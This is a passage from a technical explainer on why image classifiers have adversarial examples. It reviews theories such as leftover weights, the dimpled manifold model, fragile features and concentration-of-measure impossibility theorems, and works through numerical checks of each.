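Longer training helps very slowly, because the loss flattens as the useful weight grows. With the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, pushing the boundary to 0.9 from each class would take about 900 million steps. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, works much faster. At 0.1% per step, the leftover weights shrink from length 10 to 0.1 in about 4,600 steps. If the useful weight is still 1 at that point, the boundary is 0.995 from each class.

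### Tilted boundaries

In the example, the leftover weights tilt the boundary away from the position halfway between the classes. Tanay and Griffin measure this tilt by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means, which is 84° in the example. At 0°, an attacker has to move an input straight towards the other class to change the predicted class, but near 90° a tiny step is enough.

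They prove that tilting a boundary along a direction with no variance doesn't change the label of any data point, as long as the tilt stays below 90°. Tilting it along a direction with a little variance changes few labels. In their example, Gaussian data has variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

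This result shows that a classifier can have high accuracy and a badly tilted boundary, but not why training would produce such a boundary. Leftover weights are one possible cause. Tanay and Griffin emphasise another, overfitting. A classifier with too little regularisation (a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay) can use low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set.

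They also constructed a problem in which the boundary does not tilt. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The support therefore consists of two 5,000-dimensional pieces in a 10,000-dimensional space. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images per class, and it gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right and almost none to those on the left. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach its boundary, which is a change of length 35. A large codimension is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Training a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that separate the classes, which removes weight from unused directions.

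*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

### Neural networks on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that leftover weights have a similar effect in a two-layer neural network. Each of the network's m hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the d input coordinates and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network combines these outputs with fixed weights of ±1/√m. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d.

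The data lies on a flat subspace through the origin, with ℓ directions leading off it. Gradient descent adds multiples of training inputs to each neuron's weights, so the part of the weights that points off the subspace never changes. If k neurons are active at an input on the subspace, the gradient of the output in the off-subspace directions is a sum of k leftover random vectors. Its length is therefore about √(kℓ/(md)), and Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least

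√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−ℓ/16</sup>. When half the neurons are active and nearly all directions lead off the subspace, this lower bound is about 0.5.

Neurons can switch on or off as the input changes, so a large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small change will flip the label. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that does flip it. Its direction depends only on the leftover weights. The same direction works for every input of one predicted class, and the opposite direction works for the other class.

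This theorem needs ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, this requirement limits the network to eight hidden neurons. The bound on the perturbation's size is also too large to be useful there. With eight neurons, two of them active and pushing towards the other class, the bound allows a perturbation of up to 45 times the network's output, while opposite corners of the image cube are 55 apart. The theorem helps explain how perturbation size scales in very high dimensions, but not how small changes affect the classification of a CIFAR-10 picture.

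As in the linear example, smaller starting weights and weight decay both help. The off-subspace gradient is proportional to the scale of the starting weights, and weight decay shrinks it by a constant factor at each step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by larger factors, off-subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but there was almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

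Real images don't meet the assumption exactly. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the remaining directions contain the other 5%, so training slowly changes those weights too. A curved manifold can also span the whole input space. The two circles from earlier sections have codimension 1, but together they vary in every direction of the plane, so a linear classifier trained on them has no unused weights. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

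### More pixels, same task

The effect of the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension depends on the starting weights and how distance is measured. In the linear example, if we increase the number of unused coordinates from 1,000 to 10,000 and keep each weight the same size, the leftover vector has length 31.6 and the boundary is only 0.03 from each class. With the starting variance of 1/d that Melamed and colleagues use, the leftover vector never grows much longer than 1, so extra coordinates hardly change the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. But the change needed per coordinate still falls, from about 0.04 with 1,000 unused coordinates to 0.004 with 100,000.

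Extra pixels do not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. At both sizes, a change of about 0.16 per pixel was needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits. But Kindermans and Staats's neural networks became more vulnerable when the resolution of the Squiggles drawings doubled.

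### Errors along the manifold and at right angles to it

Leftover weights cause errors at right angles to the data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, separate these from errors along the manifold. They define four quantities for a smooth, compact manifold:

- The standard risk is the ordinary error rate.
- The normal risk at ε is the share of inputs with an error within ε in a direction perpendicular to the manifold.
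- The in-manifold risk at ε is the share with an error within ε on the manifold itself.
- The adversarial risk at ε is the share with an error anywhere in the perturbation ball.

In the linear example, if the manifold is the axis of the first coordinate and ε = 0.2, the standard and in-manifold risks are both 0%, while the normal and adversarial risks are both 100%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε,

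adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + N(ε).

The radius doubles because the manifold point nearest to an attacked input can be up to 2ε from the original input. The last term, N(ε), covers inputs that have no error nearby, either along the manifold or perpendicular to it, but are close to another manifold point that does have an error perpendicular to the manifold.

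This extra term can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose the data fills a line segment of length 1, every point has the same label, and ε = 0.1. The decision boundary is 1 above the segment, except at 100 evenly spaced notches where it drops to 0.05. Each notch is 0.0001 wide, so only 1% of the points have an error directly above them, and the normal risk is 1%. But every point is less than 0.01 from a notch and can reach an error by moving at most about 0.051 diagonally, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

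If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that defences could therefore focus on normal perturbations, which might avoid some of the usual loss of accuracy. The notches show that such a defence would have to remove normal errors almost everywhere on the manifold, and a low rate of such errors on test inputs would not be enough.

### The dimpled manifold model

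In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and colleagues describe how training might create errors at right angles to curved, high-dimensional data. They illustrate this with red and blue clusters on a horizontal sheet inside a cube. In their experiment, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, instead of winding between them as a vertical wall, as we might expect.

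"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the data manifold. In the "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly around the clusters to put each one on the correct side. The network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, so the dimples can be shallow, which makes the boundary easier to fit. The steepness also means that a very short move off the manifold can take any training point to an input the network misclassifies. On this account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

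Small networks behaved this way when trained on points along a line in a square and on a sheet in a cube. For CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the boundary clinging to the data, but the average distance doesn't determine the boundary's shape.

To study photographs, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. They used 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. At each image, they used a flat surface of that dimension. They measured how much of an unrestricted attack lay along the surface, and how much farther an attack had to go when confined to it. The table compares their results with those expected from a random direction or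 a random surface of the same dimension.

| Data set | Share of squared length along the surface: attack | Same: random direction | Distance of confined attack ÷ unrestricted attack | Same: random surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks lay along the surface more than a random direction would on MNIST and ImageNet, and less than one would on CIFAR-10. Attacks confined to the surface had to go several times farther than unrestricted ones, but confining them to a random surface of the same size would have a similar effect. Attacks kept off the surface were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, which is also to be expected because the surface contains so few of the available directions.

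Shamir and colleagues also report that the part of the attack along the surface caused 2% to 8% of the change in the network's output, and conclude that networks mainly rely on off-manifold directions. But if the output is nearly linear and the attack follows its gradient, this percentage equals the share of the attack's squared length that lies along the surface, so it is not independent evidence.

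The surfaces are also rough approximations. On CIFAR-10, images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, about 26 times the distance to an adversarial example. (The reported squared error would imply a distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than the distance to an adversarial example.) The perturbations along the surface looked more meaningful, for example opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2. That suggests the surfaces captured some features of the images, but it doesn't establish that the boundary stays close to the manifold.

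Salvatore and colleagues object to manifold-based explanations in general, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold, which a lack of training data off the manifold cannot explain. The dimpled manifold model allows for on-manifold examples at larger distances, so the objection limits how much the model explains but does not refute it.

### The inputs a network assigns to one class

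Salvatore and colleagues begin with the network instead of the data. They define its perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{x in [0, 1]<sup>D</sup> : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases log p(c | x). They clip the pixels to the allowed range after each step and stop when the confidence exceeds 0.9.

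They estimate the dimension of the samples with the two-neighbour method from the earlier section on unknown supports and with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the two-neighbour estimate was at least 500. For natural images of one class, the same two measures were about 10 and 20. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, which matches images to text, had similarly high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish.

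Salvatore and colleagues propose that this difference in dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the input space comes close to every image. They illustrate the idea with a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre and orientation are random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The image and the centre each contribute a variance of 1/12 per coordinate, so each of the D − d directions off the ellipsoid adds 1/6. In the remaining directions, the distance is what is left after subtracting the radius.

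With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 11 for a full-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for the full-dimensional case, which matches their simulation. The formula's value is lower because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The two full-dimensional estimates correspond to distances of about 3.3 and 7.1, while an ordinary attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7. In this model, high dimension brings the ellipsoid closer, but not close enough to explain imperceptible perturbations.

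Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem is a counterexample to the general claim. The images that their classifier labels "white" with high confidence form a full-dimensional set, because small changes to any pixel do not change the label. Yet black images are far from this set.

### Does the starting noise inflate the dimension?

The samples begin as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the finished samples are still almost entirely noise, and their dimension is mostly that of the starting noise. The published figures fit this explanation closely. For a million images of pure noise, the number of samples Salvatore and colleagues used, the estimated participation ratio would be about 3,063, and the two-neighbour method would give very roughly 450.

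Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the procedure starting from natural images. The distances to the set were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare networks' distances, but the researchers don't report the dimension of the new samples. For a non-robust network, we can estimate that the participation ratio would stay near 10, because tiny changes to photographs hardly affect how the photographs vary. The same set of inputs would therefore have a measured dimension of about 3,060 or about 10, depending on where the sampling began.

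The worry is therefore justified for the participation ratio, though the set is full-dimensional in the ordinary sense. If the network's confidence is continuous, every image with confidence above the threshold has a small ball of images around it that are also above it. This is equally true of robust networks, so it can't explain why some networks are more fragile than others.

The comparison with natural images has a similar problem. People still recognise a cat after a small change to any pixel, so the set of arrays that people would call a cat is also full-dimensional. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything the network assigns to a class with a sample of photographs. A fairer comparison would replace the photographs with everything that people would assign to that class.

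Their second line of evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly trained for robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust ones. Squared distances from the starting noise also rose with robust accuracy, from near zero to about 600. Most samples looked like noise, but a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included a deer, a dog and a horse, from classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140.

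The correlation is clear, but dimension and distance are not independent measurements here. If the sampling procedure moves each noise image by a squared distance of 60, and these changes vary equally along ten directions, the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 255, even though all the original noise remains. Robust networks need larger changes by design, so we would expect a lower ratio even if dimension did not cause fragility. The recognisable samples are better evidence that robust networks respond to features that people also use.

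### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2019. They argued that images contain features that predict the label, but people don't notice these features and small perturbations can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use them.

This explanation doesn't require a low-dimensional support. Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates, and each coordinate is 0.1 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The sign of one coordinate matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 1,000 matches it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses this sum to about 0.1%. The support is the whole input space, so it contains every attacked input. Unlike the leftover weights in the first example,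 this classifier's weights are useful, and removing them would reduce its accuracy to chance.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account with an experiment that Shamir and colleagues summarise using two classes, cats and guacamole. Ilyas's team trained a network and used it to turn each training image into an adversarial example of the other class. They then trained a new network on only these altered images, using the first network's new labels, so images that still looked like cats were labelled "guacamole" and vice versa. The new network nevertheless classified ordinary test images with good accuracy.

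The two numerical examples lead to opposite predictions for this experiment. With fragile features, shifting each coordinate by 0.2 turns an average of 0.1 into −0.1, so the altered inputs have exactly the distribution of real inputs with the new label. A second classifier trained on them would be 99.9% accurate on ordinary inputs. With leftover weights, the attack barely changes the useful coordinate, which is now paired with the wrong label. A second classifier would learn this reversed pairing and get every ordinary input wrong.

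Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples can also explain the result. The attack moves cat images down through the first network's boundary and guacamole images up through it. The second network's boundary closely follows this displaced surface and then bends back towards its original position, so ordinary images end up on the correct side. They support this with a diagram but no measurements. A flat boundary through the original sheet would also separate the altered images, but ordinary images would lie exactly on it, so their explanation works only if the second boundary follows the displaced surface closely.

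Shared features also make it easier to explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. In the leftover-weight example, two networks start from independent random weights, so an attack of length 0.2 on one typically changes the other's total by only 0.06, far less than the required 1. Networks that have learned the same fragile features should fail on many of the same inputs. Shamir and colleagues call transfer their main open problem.

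Chen and Liu offer a manifold-based explanation in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They model a classifier as the product of a function that separates the classes and a factor that decreases with distance from the learned shape of the data. In their two-class version, this factor is (r − t)/(r + t) at distance t, so it becomes negative beyond distance r and reverses the label. Under this model, two networks that have learned similar shapes will fail in similar places. But the factor depends only on distance, so random noise slightly longer than r should reverse the label almost as reliably as an attack. Song and colleagues found that random noise did far less damage on CIFAR-10 than attacks of the same maximum size.

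Training with smaller starting weights could further distinguish the two accounts. If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, smaller starting values should improve robustness without reducing accuracy, as Melamed and colleagues found for attacks off the subspace. But they had projected the MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions, which removed any fragile features in the other directions. On unaltered photographs, if fragile features are the cause, much of the vulnerability should remain, because the network would learn those features from any starting point.

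The two causes can operate in the same network. Tanay and Griffin's classification of adversarial examples includes both. Some examples affect even the most accurate linear classifier, because it gains accuracy by tilting, while others come from further tilting that does not improve accuracy. The mislabelling experiment is strong evidence that useful but fragile directions exist in real images. No experiment discussed here measures how much of a photograph classifier's vulnerability comes from these directions and how much from directions that training did not affect.

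## Does the shape of the support make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The previous section looked at training as the cause of adversarial examples, but in several theorems the cause is the data. These theorems show that for some high-dimensional distributions, any classifier with a small error rate has an error close to nearly every input, and some apply even to perfect classifiers. None of them holds for every support, and on common image data sets the limits they imply allow far more robustness than trained networks achieve.

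### Concentration of measure on a sphere

Suppose we draw a point uniformly at random from the unit sphere in n dimensions. The squares of its coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. For large n, each coordinate is approximately Gaussian with that standard deviation, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole.

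If we add to one hemisphere every point within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface, the enlarged hemisphere covers 55% of an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions it covers 98.7%, because 0.1 is more than two standard deviations of the height above the equator.

An isoperimetric inequality extends this result to sets of any shape. Of all the sets that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when we add a margin. So if a set covers at least half of the 500-dimensional sphere, at least 98.7% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of that set. Among smaller sets of equal size, the one that grows the least is a cap, the part of the sphere within a fixed distance of a pole.

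This property is called concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, express it with the concentration function

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(E<sub>b</sub>) : μ(E) ≥ 1/2},

where μ is the distribution and E<sub>b</sub> contains all points within b of the set E. The function gives the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set with probability of at least one half. For the 500-dimensional sphere, α(0.1) is about 1.3%.

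### Errors on the concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues used concentration to explain an experiment on the two spheres from earlier sections, which have radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They reported an error rate below 1 in 10 million, but at 95% confidence this test only supports a bound of about 1 in 7 million.

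They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves. They used PGD but rescaled the point to its original length after each step, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The attack found no errors when they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, which does not prove that there were none.

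A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. This "quadratic network" labels a point "outer" if

Σαᵢzᵢ² > 1,

where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the αᵢ are learned. It is correct on both spheres exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ. Coefficients that are too large and too small then cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is too large, where nothing cancels it.

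The quadratic network trained on one million points made no errors on 20 million test points, although well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range (Gilmer and colleagues give both 325 and 394). All 500 were correct when the network was trained with an unlimited supply of new points.

### How the error rate limits the distance

Gilmer and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on the inner sphere limits the average distance to the nearest error. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the rest of the sphere on average. Suppose a model mislabels 1% of the sphere. A Gaussian exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap of this size begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.104, above the equator. Most points are close to the equator, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10.

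On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has a radius of only 0.2, and the average point is about 1.4 away from it.

In general, the average distance is at most about Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ(E))/√n, where μ(E) is the error rate and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table gives this limit for unit spheres in 500 dimensions and in the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

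| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 0.0001% | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Robustness is therefore expensive on the sphere. Doubling the distance from 0.104 requires an error rate about 6,000 times lower.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this limit on 60 trained networks, using three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its average distance to an error was close to the limit. Even an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve as the quadratic network.

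The limit doesn't fully explain the distance of 0.18, because that network's error rate was too low to measure. At the highest error rate consistent with the test on the inner sphere, 3 in 10 million, the limit would be 0.22. At a rate of 10<sup>−20</sup>, it would be 0.41. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the rule that switches from "inner" to "outer" at radius 1.15.

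### The general impossibility theorems

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument from spheres to any distribution with a small concentration function α. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To see why, suppose at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but at most α(b) of the probability would lie within b of those inputs. The error set has probability greater than α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of one of those inputs, which is a contradiction.

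On the 500-dimensional sphere, a 2% error rate therefore puts more than half of the inputs within 0.1 of a misclassified point, and at least 98.7% within 0.2.

Their theorem also covers any distribution with independent coordinates, if we measure distance by the number of coordinates that change. With 3,072 independent colour values and a 1% error rate, changing 169 values would be enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues do not settle whether image distributions are concentrated.

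Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not need the classifier to make any errors on the original inputs. They assume that each class has a bounded density on the unit sphere or the unit cube. On the sphere, suppose a classifier assigns class c to at most half of the surface. A random input from class c is then misclassified, or has a wrongly labelled point within ε, with probability at least

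1 − V<sub>c</sub> √(π/8) e<sup>−(n−1)ε²/2</sup>,

where V<sub>c</sub> is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the region where the classifier gives other labels. That region covers at least half of the sphere, so only a tiny part of the sphere is farther than ε from it. The class can put at most V<sub>c</sub> times that part's area into it.

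For example, suppose two classes fill opposite hemispheres in 500 dimensions. A perfect classifier exists, but 97% of all points are within 0.1 of the class boundary. Moving a point across the boundary also changes its correct label, so the move counts as an attack under the corrupted-instance convention but not under the error-region convention.

For the cube and straight-line distance, the corresponding probability is at least

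1 − U<sub>c</sub> e<sup>−πε²</sup>/(2πε),

where U<sub>c</sub> is the highest density of the class. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct this to π, which agrees with the proof.) If a class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U<sub>c</sub> is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of its inputs. For arrays the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart, so this is a small change.

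Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption about how the data arises. Each image is g(z), where z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and g is a smooth generator. In the simplest case, g never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images with a differently labelled image within η is at least

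1 − √(π/2) e<sup>−η²/(2L²)</sup>.

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof works in the space of z, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets there. If L is 1 and we scale images to a typical length of √d, a change of length 2 is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The differently labelled images in this theorem are outputs of the generator, so they lie on the support. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that unrestricted attacks need not be much stronger than attacks that stay on the support. A classifier can be modified to move each input to the nearest output of the generator before labelling it. This move at most doubles the length of an attack, so the modified classifier's robustness to unrestricted changes is at least half of the original classifier's robustness on the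 support.

The fourth result, in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018), assumes that the distribution satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This inequality limits the average distance that probability must move to turn the distribution into another one. If the other one is the distribution restricted to a classifier's errors, and the error rate is p, the average distance is at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)). For Gaussian noise, σ is the standard deviation per coordinate. With a 1% error rate, the nearest error is therefore at most about 3σ away on average, whereas a random noise vector in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55σ. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that MNIST might not satisfy the inequality.

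### Why these theorems do not cover every support

Concentration depends on how probability is spread over the support and on how we measure distance, so a high-dimensional input space does not guarantee it. Gilmer's data set, for example, is high-dimensional but not concentrated as a whole. Each sphere is highly concentrated, but the inner sphere has half of the probability, and enlarging it by less than 0.3 does not reach the outer one. For the complete data set, α(b) is therefore at least one half for every b below 0.3, and the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues covers only classifiers with an error rate above 50%. To learn anything about accurate classifiers, we have to apply the theorem to each sphere separately.

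An even simpler support consists of finitely many points, all more than 2ε apart. A classifier that correctly labels the whole ball of radius ε around each point has no adversarial examples, however many dimensions the space has. If it mislabels one ball, inputs in the other balls are unaffected.

The cube theorem is uninformative when a class's density is high, and in many dimensions even a support slightly narrower than the cube has a high density. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is about 10<sup>141</sup>, and for ε = 10 the lower bound on the probability is negative. If the support has zero volume, as the manifold hypothesis implies, U<sub>c</sub> is infinite and the bound is uninformative at every ε.

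Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding small uniform noise to each pixel, which gives the support a positive volume. The theorem then applies, but it is rarely useful. Suppose a class fills a 30-dimensional unit cube, with the other 3,042 colour values fixed, and we add noise of up to 8/255 to every value. The density is then around 10<sup>3658</sup>, and the theorem's limit becomes positive only for changes longer than about 52, which is almost the full diagonal of the input space.

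Shafahi and colleagues also show that extra pixels alone do not lower the limit on robustness. If we replace every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the ℓ2 norm of the image. With ordinary training, classifiers on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool, which they attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the measured robustness curves scaled roughly as the theorem predicts.

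Adversarially trained classifiers for 56-by-56-pixel MNIST digits were also far more robust than those for CIFAR-10, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues take this as evidence that the highest possible robustness is lower for more varied images. The evidence is only suggestive, because a trained classifier may be much less robust than the best possible one. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

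The generator theorem has exceptions too. A circle is a smooth image of a single Gaussian number, but with d = 1 the limit allows changes larger than the circle. If the classes lie on separate pieces, the generator must jump between them, and the theorem gives no information about changes smaller than the jump. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent numbers.

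### How concentrated are image data sets?

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their limit could explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off 1% of the digits along a direction in which the data varies greatly. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The distribution of digits therefore allows errors to be about five times farther away at a similar error rate.

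*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this kind of test into a general method. The method searches a sample for an error set of a required size that contains as few other inputs as possible when expanded by ε. Without restrictions, the search could pick tiny regions around individual sampled images, so the method limits the complexity of the set. The estimate converges to the true concentration as the sample and the allowed complexity grow together. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robustly trained models had far more errors under attack than concentration made unavoidable.

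*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found error sets with even lower robust error by searching among half-spaces. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the best set from the earlier method implied a robust error of 18.1%. The new method lowered this to 6.3% for the same minimum error rate. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these data sets.

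This conclusion does not require knowing the support. Once the search has produced an error set, we can use new samples to estimate how much probability lies within ε of it. But the corresponding classifier is hypothetical, because it gives the right answer everywhere outside the chosen half-space, and building it would require knowing the right answers in advance.

A real classifier's mistakes are also unlikely to form a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only error sets in which people's labels are uncertain enough, because the images that trained classifiers get wrong tend to have uncertain labels. This restriction lowered the estimated limits on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting, including one where ordinary concentration allowed up to 90%. The new limits are more realistic, but they apply only to classifiers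 that err on ambiguous images.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with trained networks on images from a generator with 100 latent numbers. The table gives how large a change, as a share of the typical image length, is enough to alter the label for a quarter of the images.

| Data set | Theoretical limit | Networks, changes on the support | Networks, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.36 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
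| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.005 to 0.008 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

On CIFAR-10, even the adversarially trained network was about 50 times more fragile to unrestricted changes than the theorem's limit on robustness requires. The limit may overstate the achievable robustness because it relies on a conservative estimate of the generator's smoothness, but the theorem still doesn't explain most of the observed fragility.

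Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube each class occupies at different resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and generated images, and drew a box around each class along its principal directions. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. With boxes this small, the cube theorem is informative only for changes of at least 0.5 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 1. Real attacks needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01.

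The boxes are probably smaller than the true supports. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with only 300 images per class, which they rotated, cropped and filtered to create at least 30,000. At 96 by 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 colour values, so altered copies of a few hundred originals may vary very little in many directions. The boxes could therefore shrink with resolution partly because the number of originals is fixed. But the theorem is uninformative even for the largest boxes, which occur at the lowest resolution.

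### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what a distribution must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if at most a share δ of inputs have an error within ε. Their first theorem shows that if such a classifier exists, at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a set of volume at most Ce<sup>−nε</sup>. Here n is the number of dimensions, and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes robustness harder.)

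In the proof, a robustly classified input must lie at least ε from the boundary of its region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. The condition is easy to meet for the same reason. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only 10<sup>−141</sup> of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the set can be almost as wide as the region around it.

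Small volume is not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The second theorem therefore adds a condition on overlap. Suppose each class k has a set S<sub>k</sub> such that:

- at least 1 − δ of the class's probability lies in S<sub>k</sub>;
- at most γ of it lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Then the classifier that labels each input by the nearest set is (ε, δ + γ)-robust. The proof, which does not use volume, is the earlier separation argument with a small share of inputs allowed to violate the separation.

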